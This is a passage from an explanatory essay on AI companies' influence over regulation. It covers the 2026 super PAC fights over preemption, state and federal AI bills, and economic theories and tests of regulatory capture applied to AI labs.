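# Does Effective Policy Influence by AI Companies Serve Public Safety and the Public Interest?

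## The question, the companies and the ways they influence policy

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) help decide how governments regulate it. They meet legislators, comment on proposed rules, suggest legal text, fund research and, directly or through their executives and investors, pay for political campaigns. The central participants are the AI labs, meaning the developers of the most capable general-purpose models: OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude and was founded by former OpenAI employees in 2021; Google DeepMind; Meta; and xAI. People disagree about whether the public gains or loses when these companies succeed in shaping policy. In 2026 that disagreement moved into American congressional elections, with labs or their leaders on both sides.

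### Two campaigns over who should write AI law

Leading the Future began in August 2025 as a network of super PACs and nonprofit groups. A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not donate to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. The founders included OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenAI. According to Transformer's *AI embraces crypto's dirty politics* (2025), they modeled the network on Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that in 2024 backed candidates friendly to crypto, attacked unfriendly ones and often didn't mention crypto in its advertisements.

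A rival network, Public First, followed within months. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) lists Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as a $1 million donor to the network. Anthropic itself has given $40 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit that *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight* (Axios, 2026) links to one Democratic and one Republican super PAC. Public First Action is a 501(c)(4), a type of nonprofit that can campaign on policy and need not name its donors, though some news reports, such as *AI's bitter rivalry heads to Washington* (Pigman, 2026), call it a super PAC. Leading the Future's affiliate Build American AI is also a 501(c)(4).

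The networks disagree most sharply about preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws. Preemption can set a ceiling, which bars states from going further than Congress, or a floor, which overrides only weaker state laws. Leading the Future wants one national framework to replace separate state rules. Anthropic (2026), announcing its first donation to Public First Action, explained that the group opposes preemption unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards. The gap is narrower than the campaigning suggests, because Amodei has also written that a uniform federal approach would be better than a patchwork of state laws. The remaining dispute is over how strict the federal standard should be and whether states may act while there is none.

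The two networks mostly spent money on different races. The exception was the June 2026 Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district, where by Sledge's count they spent a combined $21.3 million supporting or opposing state assemblymember Alex Bores. Bores, who lost the primary, had sponsored New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. The Los Angeles Times described advertisements on one side that linked him to the convicted fraudster Sam Bankman-Fried, and advertisements on the other that presented the RAISE Act as the reason to elect him.

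Five laws and bills come up repeatedly in arguments about the labs' influence:

- SB 1047 was a California bill of 2024 that would have made developers of the largest models guard against catastrophic harm; Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.
- SB 53 is a California law of 2025 that requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols.
- The RAISE Act is a New York law of December 2025 that requires major AI companies to disclose their safety protocols and report safety incidents promptly.
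- The EU AI Act is the European Union's 2024 regulation of AI, which includes duties for providers of general-purpose models.
- The FRONTIER Act is a bill, introduced in the US House in July 2026, that would set national rules on transparency, independent audits and incident reporting for developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations.

The FRONTIER Act shows how much the type of preemption matters. Its original text would have barred states from imposing new obligations on developers in the three areas it covers. In November 2026 one of its sponsors, Representative Lori Trahan, released an outline that turns this clause into a floor, meaning a federal minimum that states can exceed, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

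### The accusations and the companies' answers

Critics of Leading the Future accuse its backers of blocking or weakening regulation while professing to support it. In Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026), Charlie Blaettler of Guardrails Alliance, a political group formed to counter Leading the Future, said that some industry leaders pay "lip service" to regulation because they know where public opinion stands, but fund a super PAC against candidates who favor it.

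The Campaign Legal Center, a nonprofit that works on election law, argues more broadly in *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) that corporations "tend to get the policies they bought and paid for" while ordinary voters go unheard. It says AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to industry-affiliated super PACs and "dark money" groups ahead of the midterms. It names both OpenAI and Anthropic as donors, so its criticism also applies to labs that ask for stricter rules.

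OpenAI had already stated in June, in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), that it had donated nothing to super PACs, candidates or campaigns. It added that Brockman and his wife, Anna, had supported Leading the Future in a personal capacity, and that no outside political group represented its views. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, told CNN that the company abstains because it wants to keep control of its political spending, as Gold reported in *Why OpenAI says it isn't spending on Super PACs*. Leading the Future denies that it opposes regulation as such. Its spokesman told the Los Angeles Times, in *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026), that it supports a "smart national regulatory framework" and ways to protect consumers.

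Some evidence suggests that OpenAI is closer to the network than the company's statement implies. Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reports that Lehane advised on the network's creation. It also quotes text messages from Nathan Leamer, the head of Build American AI, who named OpenAI as one of four entities funding his project and wrote that the corporate funders "all have a say." Leading the Future and OpenAI both deny that OpenAI paid anything, and OpenAI says Lehane has no current involvement. The messages show how one insider understood the arrangement, which is weaker evidence than a record of payment. The Brockmans, who had given $25 million, later backed out of giving another $25 million. Greg Brockman said the super PAC had become a "distraction" at OpenAI, according to Marketplace's *AI spending takes center stage ahead of midterms* (2026).

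Anthropic faces the opposite accusation, that it promotes fear to win rules that favor it. On October 14, 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, wrote on X that the company was running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering." Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* (2025) reports that Sacks was replying to Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who had described AI as a "real and mysterious creature." Sacks also blamed Anthropic for a "state regulatory frenzy." His accusation implies that alarmed officials adopt rules that a rich lab can afford to follow but a small competitor cannot.

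A week later, Amodei (2025) replied in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* that SB 53, which Anthropic had supported, exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million. He wrote that harming startups would make no sense because they are among Anthropic's most important customers. In its February 2026 donation announcement, Anthropic added that effective governance means more scrutiny of developers like itself.

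The exemption is a good answer to the claim that SB 53 burdens startups, but it doesn't address the possibility that a large company wants a law to codify what it already does, so that its own costs barely change and its competitors have to catch up. A former congressional staffer raised this possibility in an interview for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), by Wei, Ezell and colleagues.

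When Anthropic announced its second $20 million for Public First Action in July 2026, it said that neither donation could be used to influence the election of any candidate. The restriction probably matters less than it sounds, since money that covers a group's educational work frees other donors' money for other uses. The group also had substantial funding from other donors. By the end of June, Anthropic had announced only its first $20 million, but Public First Action said it had raised more than $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

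Amodei and Sacks returned to the argument in August 2026, in posts that The Indian Express reported in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei defends AI warnings*. Amodei called equating regulation with capture "an overly simplified picture of the world" and said many people see regulation as a constraint on corporate power. Sacks replied that regulation often comes about because wealthy industry groups persuade the government to write the rules they want. The Campaign Legal Center holds much the same premise but concludes that the country should limit political money, whereas Sacks uses it as a reason to distrust AI regulation.

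### Three separate questions

These accusations and replies run together at least three questions:

1. Did the company change the policy? The comparison is with the counterfactual, meaning what the government would have decided had the company not tried to influence it.
2. Did the change make people safer or better off?
3. Could citizens and their representatives see who shaped the decision, contest it and reverse it?

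In much of the public argument, people answer one of these when the accusation concerned another. OpenAI's statement that it gave no money addresses who paid, but not whether the laws that Leading the Future wants would be good. Amodei's defense of SB 53 is mostly about whether the law is sensible, but private access can shape the wording of a sensible law too. The Campaign Legal Center's complaint that money drowns out voters would apply even if the resulting law were excellent.

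The revenue exemption in SB 53 shows that the answers can differ within a single provision. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had proposed an early version of it, which suggests the company affected the text, although legislators who wanted to protect startups might have written a similar exemption anyway. It is less clear whether the exemption helps the public. It spares small firms a cost, but it would also spare a firm with little revenue that managed to train a dangerous model. As for democratic accountability, the legislature passed the bill by public vote, but Amodei's statement appeared after the governor had signed it, so a citizen who first learned of Anthropic's role from that statement could not have objected before the vote.

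Election spending also raises the accountability question. The Los Angeles Times found that both networks largely avoided mentioning AI in their advertisements. One advertisement for Representative Celeste Maloy of Utah, whom the Anthropic-backed network supported, used President Trump's praise of her. Another, for Representative Val Hoyle of Oregon, was about drug companies and local jobs. Voters could look up the committee that paid for such an advertisement, but they couldn't tell from its text what the donors hoped to get from Congress.

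### How companies reach policymakers

Wei and colleagues divide the channels of influence into direct ones, which act on policymakers, and indirect ones, which act on people policymakers listen to.

The most familiar direct channel is the meeting, which can be a private appointment, a dinner or an informational panel. Amodei, for instance, has visited Democratic Senator Elizabeth Warren to support a ban on sending powerful Nvidia chips to China. Trade associations lobby on behalf of many companies at once. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, opposed a broad Connecticut AI bill at a committee hearing in March 2026 and asked the governor to veto it in May. The governor signed the bill anyway, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), so lobbying is not always effective.

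Testimony and written comments leave a public record. Chhabra (2025), Anthropic's head of national security, presented the company's position to a Senate subcommittee in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*. Written comments usually answer a government request. The White House science office asked for submissions before the White House published its AI Action Plan in 2025. Anthropic later wrote in *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* that many of the plan's recommendations "reflect" its response. That wording is equally consistent with the company having persuaded officials and with officials having already agreed.

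A company can go further and draft a provision itself, as Anthropic did with the early version of the SB 53 exemption. It can also write rules for its own conduct and offer them as a template. Wei and colleagues cite Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary commitments from 2023, as an example, and report that experts worry such documents set the agenda for regulation.

Former officials bring companies contacts and knowledge of procedure. Cédric O, a former senior French official, had a reputation as a critic of the technology industry. He co-founded the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for a provision of the EU AI Act that would have exempted the company. Amodei has written that every major AI company hires policy experts from both parties and from recent administrations.

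Donations include gifts to super PACs, nonprofits and a president's inaugural committee. They also include contributions from the corporate PACs of Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft, and these PACs are allowed to give directly to candidates. Donations may have an effect before anyone spends the money. In 2023, Andreessen Horowitz announced that it would fund candidates who shared its views and oppose those who did not. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees reported that many elected officials took this as opposition to any regulation of general-purpose AI.

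Wei and colleagues also count control over information as a direct channel of influence. Labs know far more about their models than governments do, and can withhold unflattering information or overload officials with technical detail. The social standing of technology executives can have a similar effect if officials defer to them on matters outside their expertise.

AI companies can also influence policy indirectly, through universities, think tanks, the press, private standards bodies and the general public. A company can fund a university laboratory without dictating its findings, and make the views of researchers who already agree with it more prominent by endowing professorships or offering seats on advisory boards. Many academics also depend on companies for the computing power that research on large models requires. Industry groups produce their own research. The Computer & Communications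 Industry Association's chief economist estimated that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, based on the association's own assumptions about AI adoption and productivity. Groups also use advertising to reach policymakers through voters. Build American AI, for example, ran social media advertisements calling on Congress to pass a national standard. Indirect influence is harder to establish than direct influence because it requires showing both that the company swayed the intermediary and that the intermediary swayed the policy.

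### What counts as regulatory capture

The term Sacks uses in his accusation, regulatory capture, has a long history in social science. Wei and colleagues define it as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers through particular mechanisms. Under this definition, a law that companies successfully lobbied for is not capture if it serves the public interest, and neither is a bad law that no company influenced.

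They don't treat all industry influence as capture, for a practical reason. Regulators need technical expertise and knowledge of what happens inside companies, and in AI the labs have much of both. If officials wrote rules without talking to developers, the rules might be unworkable or address the wrong risks. On this definition, influence becomes capture when it leads to regulation that unjustly puts private interests ahead of public ones.

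The definition also covers both accusations from the 2026 campaigns. In the classic model, which the economist George Stigler set out in 1971, established companies seek strict rules, such as licensing requirements, to keep out new competitors. Sacks's charge against Anthropic fits this model. Later scholars extended the idea to companies that lobby for weak rules, lax enforcement or no rules at all, which is closer to what critics say of Leading the Future. Wei and colleagues warn that companies and investors also accuse others of capture when it serves their own interests, and include statements by Andreessen Horowitz among their examples.

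They do not try to settle which outcomes in AI policy would count as capture, because the goals of AI regulation are contested and sometimes conflict. A rule that delays a model's release may prevent an accident but also hold back a useful medical tool. Anyone who calls such a rule captured first has to say whether the public should care more about preventing the accident or getting the tool.

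## What theories of lobbying predict

David Sacks and the Campaign Legal Center both assume that wealthy industries tend to get the rules they want. Economists and political scientists have tested and revised that idea since the 1970s. Their theories differ on how companies influence governments, so they make different predictions about, for example, which rules a company will support and whether it will lobby its allies or its opponents.

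### Why an industry might want regulation

For much of the twentieth century, most economists saw regulation as a way for governments to correct market failures such as monopoly. Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), argued instead that industries usually acquire regulation, and that governments design and operate it mainly for the industry's benefit. One reason is that a regulation can matter far more to each company than to each consumer. An import quota that adds a little to each household's fuel bill may be worth millions to an oil refiner. The household has no good reason to study the quota, while the refiner knows what it is worth and has relatively few other companies to organize with.

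Stigler listed four things an industry may seek from government: cash subsidies, control over the entry of new competitors, measures that hold back substitute products or encourage complementary ones, and price-fixing. He expected every industry with enough political power to seek control over entry, because a subsidy on its own attracts new firms that take a share of it. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, then the US airline regulator, which had not allowed any new major airlines since its creation in 1938.

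He also tested the theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Railroads competed with trucks mainly over short distances, so trucks threatened them most where rail journeys were short. Across 48 states, the limits for four-wheel trucks were higher where farmers had more trucks, the average rail haul was longer and the roads were better. These three factors explained about half of the variation. The first two fit a contest between farmers and railroads, but the third fits public concern about damage to roads, so Stigler's data are also partly consistent with regulation in the public interest.

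Stigler's theory predicts that leading AI labs will seek licenses or other requirements that newcomers struggle to meet. He also expected politicians to treat an industry's smaller members generously. When the US government distributed oil import quotas in 1959, the smallest refiners received quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily oil input, and the largest only 3.8%. An exemption for small companies, like the one in SB 53, is therefore compatible with an industry having shaped the law.

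Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in his article, though later scholars associated it with him. Many of them also think he overclaimed, and an essay in ProMarket lists this first among the article's five main weaknesses.

### Voters and moral allies

Sam Peltzman, another Chicago economist, published the best-known correction in 1976. In his model, a politician sets a regulated price to win as much political support as possible. A higher price raises the industry's profit, which gains the politician support from producers, but it also costs votes among consumers. If support M depends on price p and profit π, the politician stops raising the price when the two effects cancel out:

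(support gained per extra dollar of profit) × (extra profit from a small price rise) = (support lost from that price rise)

Near the price a monopolist would choose, a further rise adds almost no profit but still loses votes, so the politician sets a lower price and the industry gets only part of what it wants. How much it gets depends on how well consumers are organized and how closely they are watching. For AI, this suggests that labs will have more success influencing technical definitions that few voters notice than rules on subjects such as children's safety, where many voters already have strong views.

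In a later essay for *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (Lancieri, Zingales and colleagues, 2022), Peltzman now separates the creation of regulation from its operation. Industries often resist new regulation, and his examples are consumer protection in the early twentieth century, labor law in the 1930s and social regulation in the 1970s. But once a regulator exists, the industry usually has a large part in deciding what it does. An AI lab that opposes a bill and later helps write the guidance under it would fit this pattern.

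The essay also describes a case in which a well-organized industry's lobbying power looked decisive but did not survive a change in circumstances, as may happen elsewhere. In 1970–71 Peltzman sat on a federal committee that was considering more competition between railroads and trucking companies. The truckers and their union lobbied hard against it, while the railroads and their customers did little, though they stood to gain. The Republican leader in the House, Gerald Ford, told the committee that his members were frightened of the vote, and the proposal failed. Four years later Ford, by then president, revived it, and by 1980 Congress had enacted everything on the committee's agenda. Peltzman attributes the change to inflation, which had made falling prices politically valuable, and to the cost of rescuing bankrupt railroads.

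In 1983, Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked at the Federal Trade Commission, described how commercial interests and moral campaigners can support the same rule. His "bootleggers and Baptists" theory takes its name from laws in the American South that banned Sunday alcohol sales. Baptists supported the bans on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, profited because their legal competitors had to close for the day. A politician could please both groups while citing only the Baptists' moral reasons. The theory predicts that lasting rules will often have both moral and commercial supporters, and that the commercial supporters will care most about the details, such as which products a rule covers.

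R Street, a think tank that favors limited government, casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists. The label could equally fit people on the other side. Companies that want to override state AI laws can find sincere allies among people who worry about startups or about competition with China. In either case, the theory explains how a rule attracts enough support to pass. It doesn't show that the rule is bad, since a ban on Sunday liquor sales might reduce drunkenness even though bootleggers like it.

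### Information, help and status

Stigler, Peltzman and Yandle mostly treat politics as a contest for votes and money. Other theories focus on what officials know, how much time they have and whom they respect.

In 1982 Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel modeled an expert who knows something that a decision-maker doesn't and who wants a somewhat different outcome. In a simple version, the strictness of a rule that would be best for the public is a number between 0 and 1, and the official considers every value equally likely. A lab knows the true number but always prefers a rule that is 0.1 laxer. If the official believed precise statements, the lab would always report a number 0.1 too low, so the official can't assume that the lab's number is true.

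The lab can still credibly say whether the number is above or below 0.7. The official then chooses the middle of that range, 0.85 or 0.35. When the true number is exactly 0.7, the lab wants 0.6, which is equally far from both choices, so it gains nothing by misreporting when the number is higher or lower. The official can learn less as the lab's preferences move further from the public's, and can learn nothing from the lab once the gap reaches 0.25.

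Gene Grossman and Elhanan Helpman extended this reasoning in their 2001 book *Special Interest Politics*. If lobbying is expensive, an official can infer that an issue matters to a group from its decision to lobby. An official can also learn more from two groups with opposing interests than from either alone. These models predict that officials will discount self-serving claims and give more weight to statements that require the speaker to give something up. They also support consulting companies, since an official who refuses to listen to biased experts may know less as a result.

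Lobbyists nevertheless spend much of their time with legislators who already agree with them, which is puzzling if their purpose is to persuade. In 2006, Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff proposed an explanation, that lobbying is a "legislative subsidy." Legislators have more goals than they have time and staff to pursue. A lobbyist gives an ally research, draft text and political intelligence, and the ally then does more work on an issue both already care about. On this view, lobbying changes how hard legislators work more than how they vote. For example, if a state legislator with two assistants already wants an AI safety law, a lab that provides draft language and witnesses may help the bill get much further without changing the legislator's opinion. An observer who looked only for changed votes would miss this effect.

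James Kwak, a legal scholar, proposed a less visible mechanism, cultural capture, to help explain weak financial regulation before the 2008 crisis. Even without the offer of a donation or a future job, officials may adopt an industry's views because they identify with the people in it, regard them as having higher status or know them socially. The theory predicts the most deference where the evidence is ambiguous and where officials and company staff have similar backgrounds, both of which seem common in AI policy. The theory is hard to test because an official who defers to prestige looks much like one who was persuaded by a good argument. Researchers could test whether the same argument persuades officials less when it comes from someone with lower status.

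### What a lab's support for a rule reveals

Several of these theories predict that a large company will sometimes support regulation, so observers cannot infer its motive from its support alone. In an invented example, a safety rule costs every developer $50 million a year, which is 0.1% of revenue for a lab with $50 billion in annual revenue and 25% for a rival with $200 million. The large lab may support the rule because it expects the rule to prevent accidents. It may also expect the rival to raise its prices or close, and it would come out ahead if the rival's former customers brought it more than $50 million a year in profit. The lab would make the same public statement in either case, and its managers might have both motives.

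If companies with less than $500 million in revenue were exempt, the rival in the example would pay nothing, while the large lab would still pay $50 million. The large lab could then gain an advantage only over companies somewhat above the threshold.

Rules with a genuine safety purpose can also burden small firms more than large ones. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) reports two of Peltzman's examples. Large drug companies can bear the cost of proving that a medicine is safe and effective far more easily than small ones can. The Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010, intended to make banks safer, imposed costs that led many smaller banks to exit. Patients and depositors may still be better off on balance, so harm to small competitors counts against a rule but does not prove capture.

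A lab might also support a rule because it wants other companies to share the burden of safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a provider whose AI system other firms build on. In some conditions, the firms would collectively be willing to pay for more safety investment than the provider chooses to make on its own. With perfect enforcement, a legal minimum on the safety of the finished products never reduces anyone's safety investment in this model, but it can raise or lower the industry's profits.

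*The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2026) examines a similar division of labor and shows how minimum standards can do harm. If the law puts badly designed duties on the firm that adapts an AI model, the original developer may rely on those duties and invest less in safety itself, which can leave the product less safe overall. In the paper's mathematical model, better-designed rules improve safety and leave both firms better off. These results show that a company can profit from a rule that also benefits the public, and that a safety rule can reduce safety, but they don't estimate how often either happens.

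The amount that an official should learn from a lab's support depends on how the lab would behave if the rule were unnecessary. In a second invented example, a legislator thinks it 30% likely that a strict rule is necessary. The legislator believes that a certain lab would support the rule with probability 0.6 if it were necessary and 0.2 if it were not. The lab then announces its support. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, the legislator's estimate becomes:

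(0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.18 / 0.32 ≈ 56%

Now suppose that the rule would also bring the lab a profit, so that it would support an unnecessary rule with probability 0.5. The same announcement is worth much less:

(0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 0.18 / 0.53 ≈ 34%

How much the legislator's estimate changes depends on the ratio between the two probabilities, which was three to one in the first case and only 1.2 to one in the second. Support from a company that would lose money from a rule can be far more informative. If a lab would back a costly rule with probability 0.3 when the rule is necessary and 0.03 when it isn't, its support would raise the legislator's estimate to 81%.

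The same arithmetic applies to opposition. Suppose a company opposes nearly every rule that would cost it money, with probability 0.9 when the rule is necessary and 0.95 when it isn't. Its opposition lowers the estimated probability that the rule is necessary only from 30% to 29%. It would be a mistake to treat such opposition as a serious warning about the rule or as proof that the rule is good.

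An observer therefore learns little about whether a rule would help the public from a company's support or opposition alone. The observer also needs to know roughly what the company stands to gain, and how it has behaved when its interests favored the opposite position. Real legislators have to guess at these probabilities, and a company that knows this has a reason to build a reputation for supporting rules against its interests.

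### Is AI especially prone to capture?

Metcalf (2025), in *AI safety and regulatory capture*, argues that AI safety has "enormous potential" for capture, by which he means organizations with economic or political power using regulation to enrich themselves unjustly. He accepts that researchers, politicians and the public support safety rules, and wants lawmakers to take more care in making them. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, cites him for three features that make AI vulnerable to capture: rapid innovation, companies that know much more than officials do, and the concentration of resources in a few firms.

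Dickinson, a law professor, argues that an agency can hire good engineers and still not know how people use a product or how a company weighs its trade-offs, because this knowledge stays inside the company. Officials then have to ask companies, and dominant ones can present their own procedures as "best practices," knowing that competitors with less money or different technology will struggle to copy them.

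Dickinson's main example is the California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018. A wealthy real estate developer had funded a ballot initiative on privacy, and legislators hurried to pass their own law before voters could approve the initiative. According to Dickinson, the legislators relied partly on language from lobbyists and industry insiders, which softened the requirements. Large companies could absorb compliance costs more easily than small ones. Technology companies later commented on the proposed regulations, funded white papers and hired former officials to run their compliance departments.

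Dickinson's own example doesn't fully support his conclusion that the real choice is between the status quo and "whatever Google might wish the law to be." He acknowledges that the law meaningfully expanded users' rights and prompted other jurisdictions to consider doing the same. Technology companies presumably would not have chosen that outcome without the ballot initiative's threat of something stricter. The episode looks more like Peltzman's compromise between industry and voters than like Stigler's acquired regulation.

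Another reply to the accusation of capture is that not every safety rule amounts to it. Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation*, written during the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England, made this argument and noted that challengers as well as market leaders were asking governments to intervene. The challengers' requests are hard to explain if the only purpose of regulation is to protect the leaders, although a challenger may want rules that hamper its rivals.

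The features Metcalf identifies could also help companies that want weak rules, since superior knowledge makes it easier to convince officials that regulation is premature. His warning is as much a reason to examine companies that lobby for a light federal standard as those that lobby for a strict one.

### Safety research as an argument against regulation

In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) argue that companies can use privacy and safety techniques to escape regulation or influence its content. They borrow a distinction between "avoidance" and "change" from the legal scholar Tim Wu, who in 2003 studied how file-sharing software helped people get around copyright law. Avoidance means arranging one's conduct so that an existing law doesn't apply or is harder to enforce, while change means altering the law itself, usually by lobbying.

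Google and Mastercard's 2018 deal to match online advertising with purchases in shops is an example of avoidance. Encryption let the companies compare their records without revealing the underlying data to each other. This gave customers some protection, but it also supported an argument that the companies were not sharing personal information at all. Google made a related argument about the draft EU AI Act in 2021. It wrote that it could not show that some datasets complied with the law, because techniques such as federated learning, which trains a model on users' own devices, would keep it from handling those datasets directly.

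Yew and Judge's main example of change is evaluations, the tests that labs use to measure what a model can do. Labs have promised to add safeguards when a model reaches certain scores. Yew and Judge see a circular argument in how companies present evaluations, as rigorous enough to support voluntary promises but too immature to support binding law. In a 2024 letter on SB 1047, Amodei wrote that the newness of this science "is a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early." OpenAI had also called the science "nascent" in 2023 and urged the government to help develop it. Company-funded research on evaluations can then prolong the wait for better tests.

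Yew and Judge extend the argument to open-source models and to alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend. Google asked the EU to leave open-source software outside the AI Act, and the final law exempts much of it, but not high-risk systems. In Anthropic's "Constitutional AI," one model checks another's outputs against written principles. Documents from the European Parliament's archive unit stated that this "ensures" the system follows the principles. Yew and Judge worry that officials who believe such descriptions will see less need for human oversight, and that automated safety checks will make it harder to decide who is liable when something goes wrong.

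They state that a technique can serve these purposes and still work. Encryption protects private messages even if it also saves a company from answering subpoenas. This caveat makes their argument more plausible but also limits what it can establish. They show that certain techniques are useful to companies facing regulation, but not that companies adopted them for that reason or that lawmakers would otherwise have acted differently. Open-source developers outside the large companies, for instance, also had reasons to want an exemption from the AI Act.

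The argument that the science is immature may also be correct. If current tests are unreliable, a law that prescribes them could lock in bad ones. The important question is whether a company that makes this argument later accepts other binding rules. Anthropic supported SB 53 a year after the letter on SB 1047, which is evidence against the idea that it wanted only voluntary commitments. But a law that makes labs publish their own safety protocols still leaves them considerable control over the tests and thresholds in those protocols, so Yew and Judge's concern still partly applies.

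### The case against a central regulator

Some writers draw the broader conclusion from Stigler that governments should not create a central AI regulator. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) bases this argument on public choice economics, which studies regulators, lobbyists and politicians as individuals with their own incentives. Ball writes that companies often shape rules without corruption, simply because officials deal with them regularly and find it hard not to defer to their expertise.

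Ball is more worried about the other groups that would lobby the regulator. AI threatens the income of lawyers, doctors, teachers, media companies and other well-organized interests. They could press a central agency to require, for example, that a licensed professional review any AI output that competes with professional work. One agency with broad powers would give them all a single place to lobby. Ball thinks elected legislators should settle such conflicts openly.

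He considers capture by technology companies less of a danger, because in recent decades they have been "remarkably unlikely" to lobby for rules that shut out competitors. There are exceptions. In their introduction to the Stigler collection, Lancieri and Zingales mention Facebook's request for regulation and Hewlett-Packard's campaign for stricter environmental controls, which they describe as a way to raise its rivals' costs. Two cases don't disprove a claim about what is usual, but they show that technology companies can use this tactic.

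Critics of central regulation disagree about what should replace it. Dickinson would rely mostly on general law, such as liability for harm and laws against fraud. Ball considers this inadequate for the most advanced systems. If criminals used an AI agent to commit 10,000 frauds in a day, he argues, the police would have to pursue each fraud, while the developer might have had little duty to prevent them. He proposes that the government authorize competing private bodies to certify labs. Labs that opted in would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their products.

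Private certifiers could have bad incentives too. Yew and Judge note that before the 2007 financial crash, banks paid the agencies that rated their bonds, which gave the agencies a reason to be generous. A lab that can choose its certifier might look for a lenient one. Ball anticipates a "race to the bottom" and includes safeguards against it, but these might not work if the labs have captured the government supervisors who must enforce them.

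*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) defends a central coordinator modeled on financial regulation. It treats capture as one of seven ways the system could fail, each requiring specific countermeasures. It also concedes that the regulator could abuse its own power, a danger that Ball's discussion of lobbying largely leaves out. Officials could use safety reports to monitor labs' capabilities for other purposes, demand hidden access to their systems, or punish labs that had fallen out of political favor. The paper notes that the US government revoked its 2023 executive order on AI and changed the mission of its federal testing institute, so nobody can assume that a government's goals will stay aligned with safety.

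Dickinson warns against comparing an imperfect present with an ideal regulator that no government could build. Supporters of central regulation can likewise fairly ask its critics to compare a partly captured agency with courts, legislatures and private certifiers as they actually work. Labs can use their money and superior knowledge to influence all of these institutions. Ball himself accepts that these political pressures will arise under any approach to regulating AI.

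## What would have to be shown

Labs can try to influence every institution that might govern them, so proof that they have influence does not show whether the public is worse off for it. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) set out what anyone alleging capture should prove. During the financial crisis of 2007–2009, they had noticed dozens of claims about captured agencies that fit the news but had little thorough evidence behind them.

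### Carpenter's test

Carpenter and Moss define capture as a process, or its result, in which an industry consistently or repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and toward its own interests, by its own intent and action. Anyone who claims that this has happened should supply three things:

1. a model of the public interest that other people could show to be wrong;
2. a shift in policy away from that public interest and toward the industry's interest;
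3. action and intent by the industry, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

The first requirement rules out circular standards. If a critic defines good regulation as regulation that no company has influenced, all influence is harmful by definition, and no evidence could show otherwise.

The use of a famous letter shows how easily people skip the other two. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated the railroads. Olney expected the commission to adopt the railroads' point of view over time. Scholars have often quoted the letter as evidence that the railroads captured the commission, but as Carpenter and Moss point out, it records only what one interested observer predicted. A leaked email in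 which an AI lab's lobbyist boasts about a friendly senator would have the same weakness.

Evidence that an industry benefits from a rule is not enough either, because nearly every regulation moves money from some people to others. The economist Kip Viscusi observed in 1992 that large textile firms stopped asking for changes to workplace limits on cotton dust once they had complied, and inferred that the firms valued the limits as a barrier to newcomers. *Detecting and Measuring Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) offers other explanations. A rule can also survive because of inertia, broad public support or a political system that makes laws hard to change, and the public's interest may coincide with the industry's on some points. These explanations would also apply if labs stopped objecting to SB 53 after publishing their safety protocols.

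Few accusations pass the whole test. Carpenter and Moss think the Civil Aeronautics Board, the airline regulator Stigler used as an example, probably comes closest among American cases. But even there, they consider the proof of industry action and intent incomplete.

The intent requirement, that a company must knowingly push regulation away from the public interest, is the most debatable of the three. Suppose a lab sincerely believes that mandatory testing is useless, persuades legislators to drop it, and then releases an untested model that contributes to deaths. Wei and colleagues' definition of capture could cover this case because it doesn't require intent, but Carpenter and Moss's could not. Carpenter and Moss accept that their strict standard may miss real cases, but argue that false accusations are currently the more common error. Intent matters for deciding whom to blame and for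 predicting what a company will do next. But the lab's sincerity doesn't make the public any safer, so an inquiry into harm doesn't need to establish intent.

### Strong, weak and corrosive capture

Carpenter and Moss also argue that capture comes in degrees. In weak capture, industry influence reduces a regulation's benefit, but the public is still better off than with no regulation. In strong capture, the damage is so great that the public would do better to abolish the regulation or replace it completely.

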